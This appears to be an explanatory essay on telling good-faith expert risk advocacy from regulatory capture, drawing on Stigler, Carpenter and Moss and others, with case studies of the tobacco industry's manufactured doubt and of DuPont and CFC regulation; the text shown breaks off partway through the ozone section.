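# Telling good-faith risk advocacy from capture when experts lobby on technology rules

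## What capture means, and three questions to ask of any expert campaign

Governments that write rules for a new technology depend on people who understand it, and many of those people stand to gain or lose from the rules. Scientists, physicians, engineers and company researchers testify to legislatures, sit on advisory panels and lobby for bans, limits or delay. Some believe the warnings they give, some want a grant, a market or a seat on the body that will oversee the technology, and many have both motives.

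An outsider cannot easily tell good-faith risk advocacy from capture. Suppose two chemists tell a legislature that a solvent causes cancer and ask for the same ban. One has no stake in the matter, and the other consults for the firm that sells the only substitute. Their testimony may be identical, down to the studies they cite. People who suspect that the second chemist sought the ban to benefit the firm usually call this "regulatory capture", a term critics now use in arguments about AI as they once did in arguments about railroads and airlines. Scholars give the term a fairly exact meaning, and most casual uses fall well short of it.

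### Stigler's theory

The idea owes most to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists had previously treated regulation as something that governments impose on an industry to protect the public. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have linked the two ever since.

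The state has a power to coerce that no firm has, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and price-fixing. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, which was Stigler's explanation for the American oil import quotas. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses little and would spend more on learning about the quota than its repeal would save. The industry has enough at stake to campaign against any legislator who refuses it.

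Stigler tested his theory partly on truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Railroads had reason to want low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler reasoned that if railroads got their way where they cared most, limits would be tighter in states where the average rail haul was short. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and also where good roads could bear heavy loads. All three patterns held, and for four-wheel trucks they accounted for about half of the variation across the 48 states. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, which let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station but 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

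The test is clever, but it doesn't establish that regulation is run mainly for one industry. Damage to highways is a public concern, as Stigler said, so the figures show legislators weighing railroads, farmers and roads together. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites the "as a rule" sentence as an example.

### A stricter definition

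Stigler also wrote, in a later note, that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. By this reasoning, whoever gained from a law was its intended beneficiary. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the passage as the source of a low standard of proof that a generation of economists then adopted. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, define capture in a way that makes the charge much harder to bring. They say an industry has captured a regulation when it has consistently or repeatedly turned the regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

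Anyone who alleges capture must therefore supply three things. The first is a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the candidates, which include the settled will of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics. The second is proof that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the special interest. The third, and hardest, is evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted on that intent effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

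Evidence that someone expected a regulator to favor an industry does not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a body grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss observe that it is evidence of what one man with a stake in the matter expected, but not of what the Commission went on to do.

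Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the special interest has made a rule serve the public less well than it could, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one. Moss and Carpenter express this distinction mathematically in *Conclusion*, in the same volume. B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its costs, C is the loss that capture inflicts, and η is the minimum net benefit that makes a policy worth having. The uncaptured rule is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is weak when C is below B − K − η and strong when C exceeds that amount.

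A rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 60 has a net benefit of 40. If capture destroys 25 of that, the capture is weak: the rule is still worth 15, and the sensible response is to repair it. Capture that destroys 50 is strong, because it leaves the public 10 worse off than with no rule. Strong capture need not be extensive. If the net benefit was only 5 to begin with, a modest favour to one firm can outweigh it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most or all regulatory systems suffer from some weak capture. This is an informed guess, based on a review of the literature and a set of mostly American case studies.

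### Why a winner proves so little

A claim of capture needs evidence of intent as well as evidence that someone benefited. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned of a "lurking danger of tautology" in inferring capture from benefit alone. Every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is almost certain to find some, whether the rule is captured or sound.

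Once large firms had paid to comply with the American standard for cotton dust in workplaces, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but laws also survive because of inertia, public support, and the many points at which American government can block a change. Carpenter and Moss wanted far more evidence before concluding that this was capture. Rules that do good on balance also benefit some firms more than others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, as saying that proving a new drug safe and effective costs so much that large established firms cope with the requirement far better than small innovators.

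The historical record sometimes doesn't support an accusation of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed incumbent stations that wanted to keep rivals off the air. Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the sources. Moss and Carpenter report that this review found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters, and that listeners and radio manufacturers supported the decision. Broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of a wider band.

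That last detail comes from Philip Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the volume that admires this kind of work but doubts the project as a whole. Wallach argues that hardly any case meets the definition. The editors' best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had admitted no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and 1971. Even there, they concede in a footnote that proof of the industry's intent and causal role remains elusive. Wallach also thinks the word serves a political purpose however it is defined, because it lets people present an accusation of bad faith as a scientific finding without having to show why the policy is bad. One contributor to the volume infers capture from the steady success of business lobbying over transport rules, although the data would look the same if business had had the better arguments.

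Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, because they think false accusation is currently the more common error. That is a reasonable trade for a historian, but a legislator who has to vote next month can't wait for such strong proof. Carpenter and Moss grant that citizens and policymakers will nearly always have to judge on inconclusive data. For these people, the three standards are more useful as a guide to what evidence to look for than as a test every suspicion must pass.

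### Weaker rules, and captors other than industry

Stigler mostly had in mind rules that keep rivals out. An industry may also want fewer rules or weaker enforcement, and Carpenter and Moss call the result corrosive capture. Their plausible examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think industries now probably push for weaker regulation much more often than for new barriers to rivals, because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and costs firms money. Experts can therefore serve a captor by insisting that a danger is unproven, as well as by insisting that it is grave.

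Which kind of capture people notice depends on their politics. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that the left finds capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while the right finds it in strict laws that burden small firms and newcomers. Coglianese also shows that "benefit" is hard to define. If lobbying cuts a rule's cost to an industry from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than under the original rule but worse off than with no rule. The public may have gained from the lobbying too, if the original rule would have cost far more than it was worth.

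Companies are not the only groups that can capture regulation. Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand, and allow in a note that labour unions or activists may value safety or the environment more highly than the public at large does. An activist group that knowingly and repeatedly pushed rules beyond what served the public would have captured them, even if nobody profited. On this broader definition, regulatory capture is the repeated diversion of regulation away from the public interest and towards a special interest, by that interest's own intent and action.

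Professions supply the experts, and Stigler treated licensing as a way for an occupation to shut out competitors. He found that licensed professions earned an average of $8,741 in 1960, against $5,768 for unlicensed ones. He assumed that the licensed professions had also earned more before licensing, so the gap does not show how much licensing raised their pay. An industry can also capture a profession. Luigi Zingales, a contributor to the Carpenter and Moss volume, argues that business has swayed academic economists, who hope for corporate board seats and need data that only companies hold. Regulators who rely on those economists could end up favouring business without being corrupted themselves. Wallach finds this argument too loose because it makes economists look captured merely for taking political constraints into account.

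### How conviction and interest work together

Some people often support a law on principle while others support it because they profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that favored laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they shut the legal competition for a day.

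The two partners want slightly different things, and the difference shows in how a law is drafted. Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers would have had no use for a law against drinking on Sundays, because they wanted less competition and just as much drinking. Yandle's main example is the 1977 American clean air law, which required scrubbers, expensive devices for cleaning exhaust gases, at every new coal-fired power plant, even if the plant burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to the high-sulphur coal of the eastern states, since a power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. An alliance like this gives an observer reason to read the technical clauses closely, though it doesn't make the law bad or its moral supporters dupes.

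Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy, described more closely the believers who are experts. An epistemic community is a network of recognised professionals who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In the case of whaling, the whale biologists formed an epistemic community, the industry's managers were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobby organised around an issue. Haas distinguishes these groups by how they would respond to contrary findings. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if the findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

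This is a prediction about conduct, so it is more useful than a guess about character. But an outsider can check it only after inconvenient evidence has appeared. The community also judges evidence by its own criteria, and Haas doubts that outsiders could always identify or evaluate those criteria.

Experts can also prevail by sheer quantity. Information capture is control of a regulator's decisions through the volume or complexity of what it must read, or through its dependence on a single source. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how American agencies must consider everything that outsiders submit on a proposed rule, with no limit on length or technicality. When the Environmental Protection Agency writes a pollution standard, a well-funded industry can keep up a stream of letters, meetings, technical comments, petitions and threatened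 lawsuits for years. Public interest groups cannot pay people to read it all, so they drop out, and the agency's staff hear from only one side.

Wagner argues that this can happen even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agency and its officials are determined to resist. Carpenter and Moss would not call that regulatory capture, since it lacks intent, but the public may still end up with the same lopsided rule.

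Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, classifies experts by how they affect a decision-maker's options. A toxicologist who reports the dose at which a solvent causes tumours is what Pielke calls a science arbiter. If the same toxicologist sets out a ban, an exposure limit and a warning label, with the likely consequences of each, they are acting as an honest broker, who clarifies or widens the options. An issue advocate narrows the options, often to one, and would press for the ban. Pielke regards open advocacy as healthy in a democracy but objects to the stealth issue advocate, who wants the ban and claims that the science requires it. On this view, disguising a preference as a finding is evidence of bad faith, but taking sides is not. Pielke thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals do, which seems right, although committees still depend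 on whoever chooses their members.

### Motive, accuracy and effect

Accusations of capture usually combine claims about why experts spoke, whether they were right, and what the law then did. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Haas acknowledges that experts who believe their shared understanding serves the common good can still do serious unintended damage, and cites a study of the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War, when European military planners put far too much faith in attack. Self-interested parties can be right, as the chemical company DuPont was when it profited from replacing compounds that did destroy ozone. A true warning can also lead to a bad rule. Pollution from coal plants was a real problem, but by Yandle's account the scrubber mandate was an expensive response shaped to suit one set of mines.

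Motive is the hardest of the three to observe, and people rarely have only one. Good-faith advocacy means pressing for a policy because one believes the claims made for it, while reporting the evidence fairly, whether or not one also gains. The belief is invisible, but the reporting leaves a record that others can check. So it makes sense to put the question about conduct, and to put it to those who want a rule and those who oppose it alike. Three questions can be asked of tobacco companies' scientists, of the chemists and biologists and physicists who campaigned over ozone, recombinant DNA and nuclear tests, and of the people who now lobby on AI:

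1. **Was the claim accurate?** Later research can answer this for the older cases. What the evidence supported at the time needs a separate answer, because a careful warning can turn out wrong and a reckless one right.
2. **How did the advocates treat evidence and interests?** The record may show whether they published findings that hurt their case, admitted uncertainty, and disclosed what they stood to gain.
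3. **Was the policy better than it would otherwise have been?** This takes two comparisons, one with having no rule and one with the rule that officials would have written without the campaign. The second is the harder, since anyone can see lobbying but, as The Regulatory Review essay points out, its influence has to be estimated against a world in which it never took place.

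## Tobacco: industry-funded doubt about smoking and disease

Tobacco companies told the public for more than forty years that nobody had proved smoking harmful. Lawsuits later forced them to hand over what their scientists, lawyers and publicists had written during those years. Few lobbying campaigns have left such a full record, and outsiders can use it to compare the companies' public claims with their private ones.

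### The evidence and the industry's reply

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and stronger evidence followed in 1950. In most of the early studies, researchers asked people with lung cancer, and similar people without it, how much they had smoked. Sceptics could object that patients misremembered. Prospective studies avoid that problem by recording people's habits first and then tracking deaths. One began in 1954 with 249,000 holders of US government life insurance. Within two and a half years, lung cancer was killing regular cigarette smokers at about ten times the rate of non-smokers.

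The public heard of the danger before those results came in. In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed cancers. That December the heads of the big American tobacco companies met and hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Its head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. They also agreed not to compete on safety by claiming that their own brands were less likely to cause "you-know-what", in the words of a planning memo quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

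On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. In the mildly worded text, which Frontline reproduces in *A Frank Statement*, the signatories said that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that authorities disagreed about the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of national repute and a board with no interest in the industry.

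They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. C. C. Little, a well-known geneticist, directed its scientific work. Nobody known to accept a link between cigarettes and disease sat on its original advisory board, and two board members received grants from it in every year they served. Little testified in 1960 that the committee had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. It also sponsored no epidemiology. In a 1989 survey of the council's grantees, only one in six thought their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

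### What the companies knew

Some executives may have believed the Frank Statement when they signed it. A lawyer for the industry later recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false, and the evidence then left a little room for doubt. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers that year and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer, but that the animal tests, though extensive, were inconclusive.

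The room for good-faith doubt shrank quickly. By 1956 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at Reynolds, had written that it was well established that cigarette smoke contained several suspect compounds, and that the company needed a way to remove them. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met leading researchers inside and outside the industry in North America and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yet in 1997 the head of Philip Morris still compared the smoking habit to eating Gummi Bears.

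The publicists understood what they were doing. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, warned its president that the industry's basic position might lead to a finding that "we are making false or misleading statements". In a 1972 memo reproduced by SourceWatch, a colleague, Fred Panzer, described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

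Lawyers suing the industry selected many of the best-known documents, so this record may suffer from the same selective reporting that the industry is accused of. But the companies had ample opportunity to contest the evidence in court. The federal government sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999 under a racketeering law first aimed at organised crime. The trial began in 2004 and lasted nine months, with live or written testimony from 246 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. The defendants' own admissions established 79 of the alleged acts of mail and wire fraud.

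### A committee the industry helped to choose

Forty years before that trial, the companies had already lost the scientific argument before a committee they had helped to pick. In 1961 four health organisations urged President Kennedy to set up a commission on smoking. The Surgeon General, Luther Terry, called a meeting in July 1962 of medical societies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute. The participants compiled a list of more than 150 scientists and physicians as candidates for the committee, and any organisation there could strike off a name without giving a reason. They took care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Donald Shopland, who joined the committee's staff, told the Cancer History Project that this "pretty much eliminated anybody who had done any work" on the subject.

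Terry chose ten people from the remaining candidates. Five of them smoked, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*. The rule against opinions also led to the resignation of the committee's first executive director, Herman Kraybill, who had told a journalist that the evidence "definitely suggests" a danger. *Smoking and Health*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, attributes the resignation to pressure from tobacco lawyers.

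The panel nevertheless found in January 1964 that cigarettes were the chief cause of lung cancer in men and the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. This was largely because the industry could veto members but had no power over what they read. They read more than 7,000 articles, with help from over 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The members also guarded their independence. *Clearing the Air*, an insiders' history by LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber (2024), describes how the panel threatened to resign as a body at a press conference after officials abruptly shortened the timetable in May 1963. And because the companies had approved the list of members, they could hardly call the result the work of anti-smoking zealots.

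Terry's planners had also separated the science from the policy by asking the ten members only to assess the hazard, not to recommend action. This left the industry's lobbyists with no proposal to attack until the findings were public.

### The 2006 judgment

The companies kept to their position for decades after the report. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they adjusted nicotine levels to sustain addiction, that they marketed to young people, and that second-hand smoke causes disease. They had also sold "light" cigarettes as safer and suppressed research. Kessler wrote that over half a century they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.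 The government did not prove its allegation that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous cigarettes.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of this in 2009, although it dismissed the two trade bodies from the case. Its reasoning is relevant to anyone judging motive from outside. Direct proof of a state of mind is rare, so the judges accepted that it could be inferred from a pattern in which a company's research established a fact, the company acknowledged it in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly denied it.

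The defendants argued that their statements about second-hand smoke were good-faith opinions, since no scientific consensus existed before 1986. The judges replied that the question was what the companies themselves knew. When a 1981 study linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer, the Tobacco Institute ran advertisements saying the study contained a statistical error. Industry consultants said privately that the institute knew there was no such error and that the study was correct.

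The ruling concerned fraud against consumers. American law broadly protects people who petition the government, so Kessler excluded six instances of testimony to Congress. The ruling therefore established deceit, but not that the deceit influenced any particular law.

### How the method worked

The tobacco industry spent a good share of its campaign money on sound research into other causes of cancer, and very little of the campaign required forged results. The industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Every good paper on asbestos made it easier to say that lung cancer had many causes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses this case, taken from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, to show how true findings can obscure another truth.

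The companies then publicised whatever helped them. In 1954 their committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the favourable studies and questioned the rest. Information capture often involves overwhelming readers with documents, but a short pamphlet can mislead a busy reader just as well if someone hostile to the conclusion chose its contents.

As the evidence grew, the tobacco companies asked for more. Asking for more evidence is not suspicious by itself, though critics now call it a delaying tactic in arguments over AI rules. The tobacco companies gave themselves away because no feasible study could have satisfied them. The Frank Statement dismissed the mouse experiments as inconclusive and the human statistics as applicable to almost any aspect of modern life, and Little considered animal experiments relevant only to animals. That left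 deliberate experiments on people, which nobody could ethically run.

Finally, the industry arranged for others to argue its case. The Council for Tobacco Research paid for "special projects" to produce results that helped the industry and witnesses for court. On second-hand smoke, the companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research so that work they directed would look independent. They also created an international programme of scientific consultants, which *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes as a means of shaping public opinion. A settlement with the American states dissolved the research bodies in 1998.

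### Honest studies, shown selectively

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner built a computer model to see whether selectively sharing honest studies could mislead a careful reader. The model's scientists test whether a new option is slightly better than an old one and share their data with colleagues. Policymakers start out sceptical and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist watches all the scientists and shows the policymakers only the results that support the wrong conclusion. In many runs, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

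A small version of the model can be worked out by hand. Suppose that living with a smoker slightly raises a non-smoker's risk of disease. Twenty research teams each follow ten pairs of non-smokers, alike except that one member of each pair lives with a smoker, and record which of the two falls ill first. If the smoke is harmful, the exposed person falls ill first 55% of the time. The policymaker considers only one alternative, that the figure is 45% and the smoke is mildly protective. This alternative is unrealistic, but it matches the model and keeps the arithmetic short. The policymaker initially believes there is a 25% chance that the smoke is harmful.

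Ten pairs is a small sample. Even if the smoke is harmful, a study has a 26% chance of finding that the exposed person fell ill first in fewer than five pairs. A typical batch of twenty studies would look like this:

| Pairs (out of 10) in which the exposed person fell ill first | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |

The policymaker updates using Bayes' rule. A pair in which the exposed person fell ill first is 55/45, or about 1.22, times as probable if the smoke is harmful as it is if the smoke is harmless. For each such pair, the policymaker multiplies the odds of harm by this likelihood ratio. For each pair in which the unexposed person fell ill first, the policymaker divides the odds by the same ratio.

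Across all twenty studies, the exposed person fell ill first in 110 pairs and second in 90, a surplus of 20. This multiplies the odds that the smoke is harmful by 1.22 to the power of 20, or about 55. The odds were 1 to 3 and are now about 18 to 1, so the policymaker is 95% sure that the smoke is harmful.

Now suppose a lobbyist delivers only the five studies in the top two rows, where the exposed person fell ill first in 18 pairs and second in 32. The same rule cuts the odds that the smoke is harmful to about 1 in 50, so the policymaker is 98% sure that it is not.

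No team cheated, and the policymaker calculated correctly but treated five hand-picked studies as though they had arrived at random. Had the policymaker known that there were twenty studies, and that the lobbyist had handed over every one that pointed away from harm, the same five papers would have been evidence that smoke is harmful. About five of the twenty studies should point away from harm if smoke is harmful, compared with about ten if it is protective. Finding only five would raise the policymaker's belief in harm from 25% to about 89%.

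In the full simulations, policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists and when the studies were larger, since large studies seldom give misleading results. Adding scientists did not help if the policymaker still heard from only a few, because the extra teams produced more misleading results for the propagandist to use. Weatherall and colleagues also tried a propagandist who ran experiments and published only the favourable ones. This also misled policymakers, especially when the propagandist split the research into the smallest possible studies. But running experiments cost money, and sharing other people's work was often more effective. Even a journalist with no agenda, who reported one study from each side in every round, slowed the policymakers' progress towards the truth.

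The model fits passive smoking better than smoking itself. The tenfold difference in deaths from lung cancer is much larger than 55 against 45, so big studies of smokers would rarely have given the wrong result. To dispute the harm from smoking itself, the companies relied more on demanding impossible standards of proof. Weatherall and colleagues also accept that a model can't establish what happened.

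### Who wrote the reviews, and what lobbyists cited

The best evidence of selection comes from research on passive smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 to see whether a review's conclusion was associated with its quality, its authors' affiliations or some other feature. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of reaching that conclusion were about 88 times as high for reviews by authors with industry ties.

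The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this odds ratio as "88 times more likely", which is a common misreading. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they grow very fast as a probability nears 100%. Industry-linked authors were about seven times as likely as the others to find no harm (94% against 13%). That is still a large gap, and readers would have had trouble spotting its source because three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

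It is unclear from the figures whether money changed anyone's mind or the industry hired people who already doubted the danger. The effect on people who relied on the reviews was the same either way.

Similar differences appear in lobbying over newer products. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich et al., 2017) compared the sources cited by each side in key comments on a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposal to regulate e-cigarettes, including possible limits on flavours. Opponents more often cited work that had not been peer reviewed and work affected by conflicts of interest.

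Such counts are useful but crude. In a comparable New Zealand study, *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, three of the citations health groups made to tobacco industry evidence were meant to expose the industry's tactics. A policy argument can also be right even if it cites a poor source, and counting citations doesn't show whether the protection flavour limits give teenagers outweighs the harm to smokers trying to quit. The regulator has also been accused of capture. In *The Regulatory Capture of FDA's Tobacco Policy*, Weiss (2024) contends that the agency's tobacco centre has failed to deliver the expected reduction in harm.

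### Sincere scientists

Defenders of industry-funded research can fairly object that many of the scientists involved believed what they wrote. Hueper was right about asbestos. Honest researchers also had reasons to doubt the early evidence on passive smoking. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), an epidemiologist describes a study whose team tried hard to identify heavily exposed people, even asking whether a spouse smoked in the bedroom. The team found no clear association with lung cancer, but drew no conclusion because it had few cases and expected any effect to be small.

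The US Environmental Protection Agency also drew criticism for its analysis of passive smoking. Opponents accused it of relaxing the usual test of statistical significance and leaving out a large 1992 study that might have changed the result.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't excuse the companies' conduct, because they influenced research by choosing which scientists to support. Weatherall and colleagues call this "industrial selection", a term from Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner. A sponsor finds scientists whose existing methods tend to give results it likes, then helps them do more research. For example, makers of certain heart drugs funded researchers who measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which they did. Researchers who counted deaths later found that the drugs were killing patients. The funded researchers didn't have to lie, or even know why they kept getting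 grants.

A funded scientist may well have acted in good faith even if the sponsor did not. It therefore makes more sense to examine the people who chose what to fund and publicise than to try to judge each author's sincerity.

### The three questions

The companies' central claim was false. In 1954 a careful person could still have said that the proof was incomplete, though not that the statistics were worthless. After the prospective studies and the 1964 report, a careful person could no longer call the proof incomplete, but the companies kept doing so until the end of the century.

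The tobacco companies' treatment of evidence is an unusually clear example of bad faith. They suppressed inconvenient findings, concealed their role in work that looked independent, and publicly denied conclusions that their own scientists accepted in private. But one defendant, Liggett, eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the authorities. The court did not include Liggett in its injunction.

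The effect on policy is harder to measure. Cigarette consumption fell by 15% in the three months after the 1964 report, but by only 5% over the whole year. That suggests authoritative information could change behaviour, and therefore that decades of organised doubt led to deaths. An estimated 20 to 25 million Americans have died from smoking since then, according to the foreword to LeMaistre and colleagues' book, but nobody can say how many of those deaths to attribute to the campaign. Tobacco laws would probably have come slowly even without it, because nearly half of American adults smoked in 1963, including many doctors and legislators, and the industry also gave generously to politicians.

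The best evidence that the companies meant to bend policy, and not just reassure customers, comes from Britain. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* discusses a 1989 planning document for a large tobacco company, which indicates that the companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. The companies promoted these agreements partly to head off binding law, then quietly got around them. If the agreements did delay effective legislation, they meet the definition of strong capture, since the public would have been better off with a wholly new rule.

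## Ozone: a correct warning and a producer that profited

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers used for decades in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists correctly warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, resisted restrictions for over a decade, began to support them in 1986, and then sold replacements at much higher prices. This case is evidence against treating profit as proof of capture, because the rule DuPont profited from was also a good one.

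### Chlorine and spray cans

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last a long time. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had built an instrument to detect traces of them, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, about a billion pounds. Lovelock assumed they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked what would happen to them in the end. They argued in the journal Nature in June 1974 that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A free chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

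Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine first takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). A loose oxygen atom then breaks up the chlorine monoxide, freeing the chlorine to start again. Chlorine is a catalyst, which the reaction does not use up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

American politicians and shoppers turned against aerosol sprays before other uses of CFCs. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment, and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Federal agencies banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols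 in 1978.

DuPont opposed all of this. It and other companies paid $3–5 million for academic research on the theory, and it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. Those figures measured the size of the industries, not the cost of changing a propellant.

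DuPont also promised in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. Two weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman, Irving Shapiro, as calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace. The remark seems inconsistent with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of Shapiro as a lawyer who thought that fighting environmental laws in public did more harm than good. If Shapiro did say it, the promise looks less meaningful, because a company that is sure the evidence will never appear gives up nothing by promising to act on it.

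Even so, DuPont took a risk that the tobacco companies never took. It had named a kind of evidence that atmospheric scientists could produce, although the word "reputable" left the company some room to decide whether they had.

### A falling estimate and an unexpected hole

In the 1970s, nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The case against CFCs rested on computer models of the stratosphere, and their results kept changing. Peter Haas notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his study of the ozone experts, that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere. Most models included at most about 150 of these and projected a hundred years ahead. They were also very sensitive to assumptions about how fast emissions would grow. Emissions that grow by 1.2% a year roughly triple in a century, but at 2.5% a year they increase almost twelvefold.

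The first big shift went against industry. A National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would deplete ozone by about 16%, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols and eventually ban the chemicals. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. In 1979, DuPont had already objected that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion and that every figure was an uncertain projection. Both points were fair, but neither refuted the prediction of future depletion.

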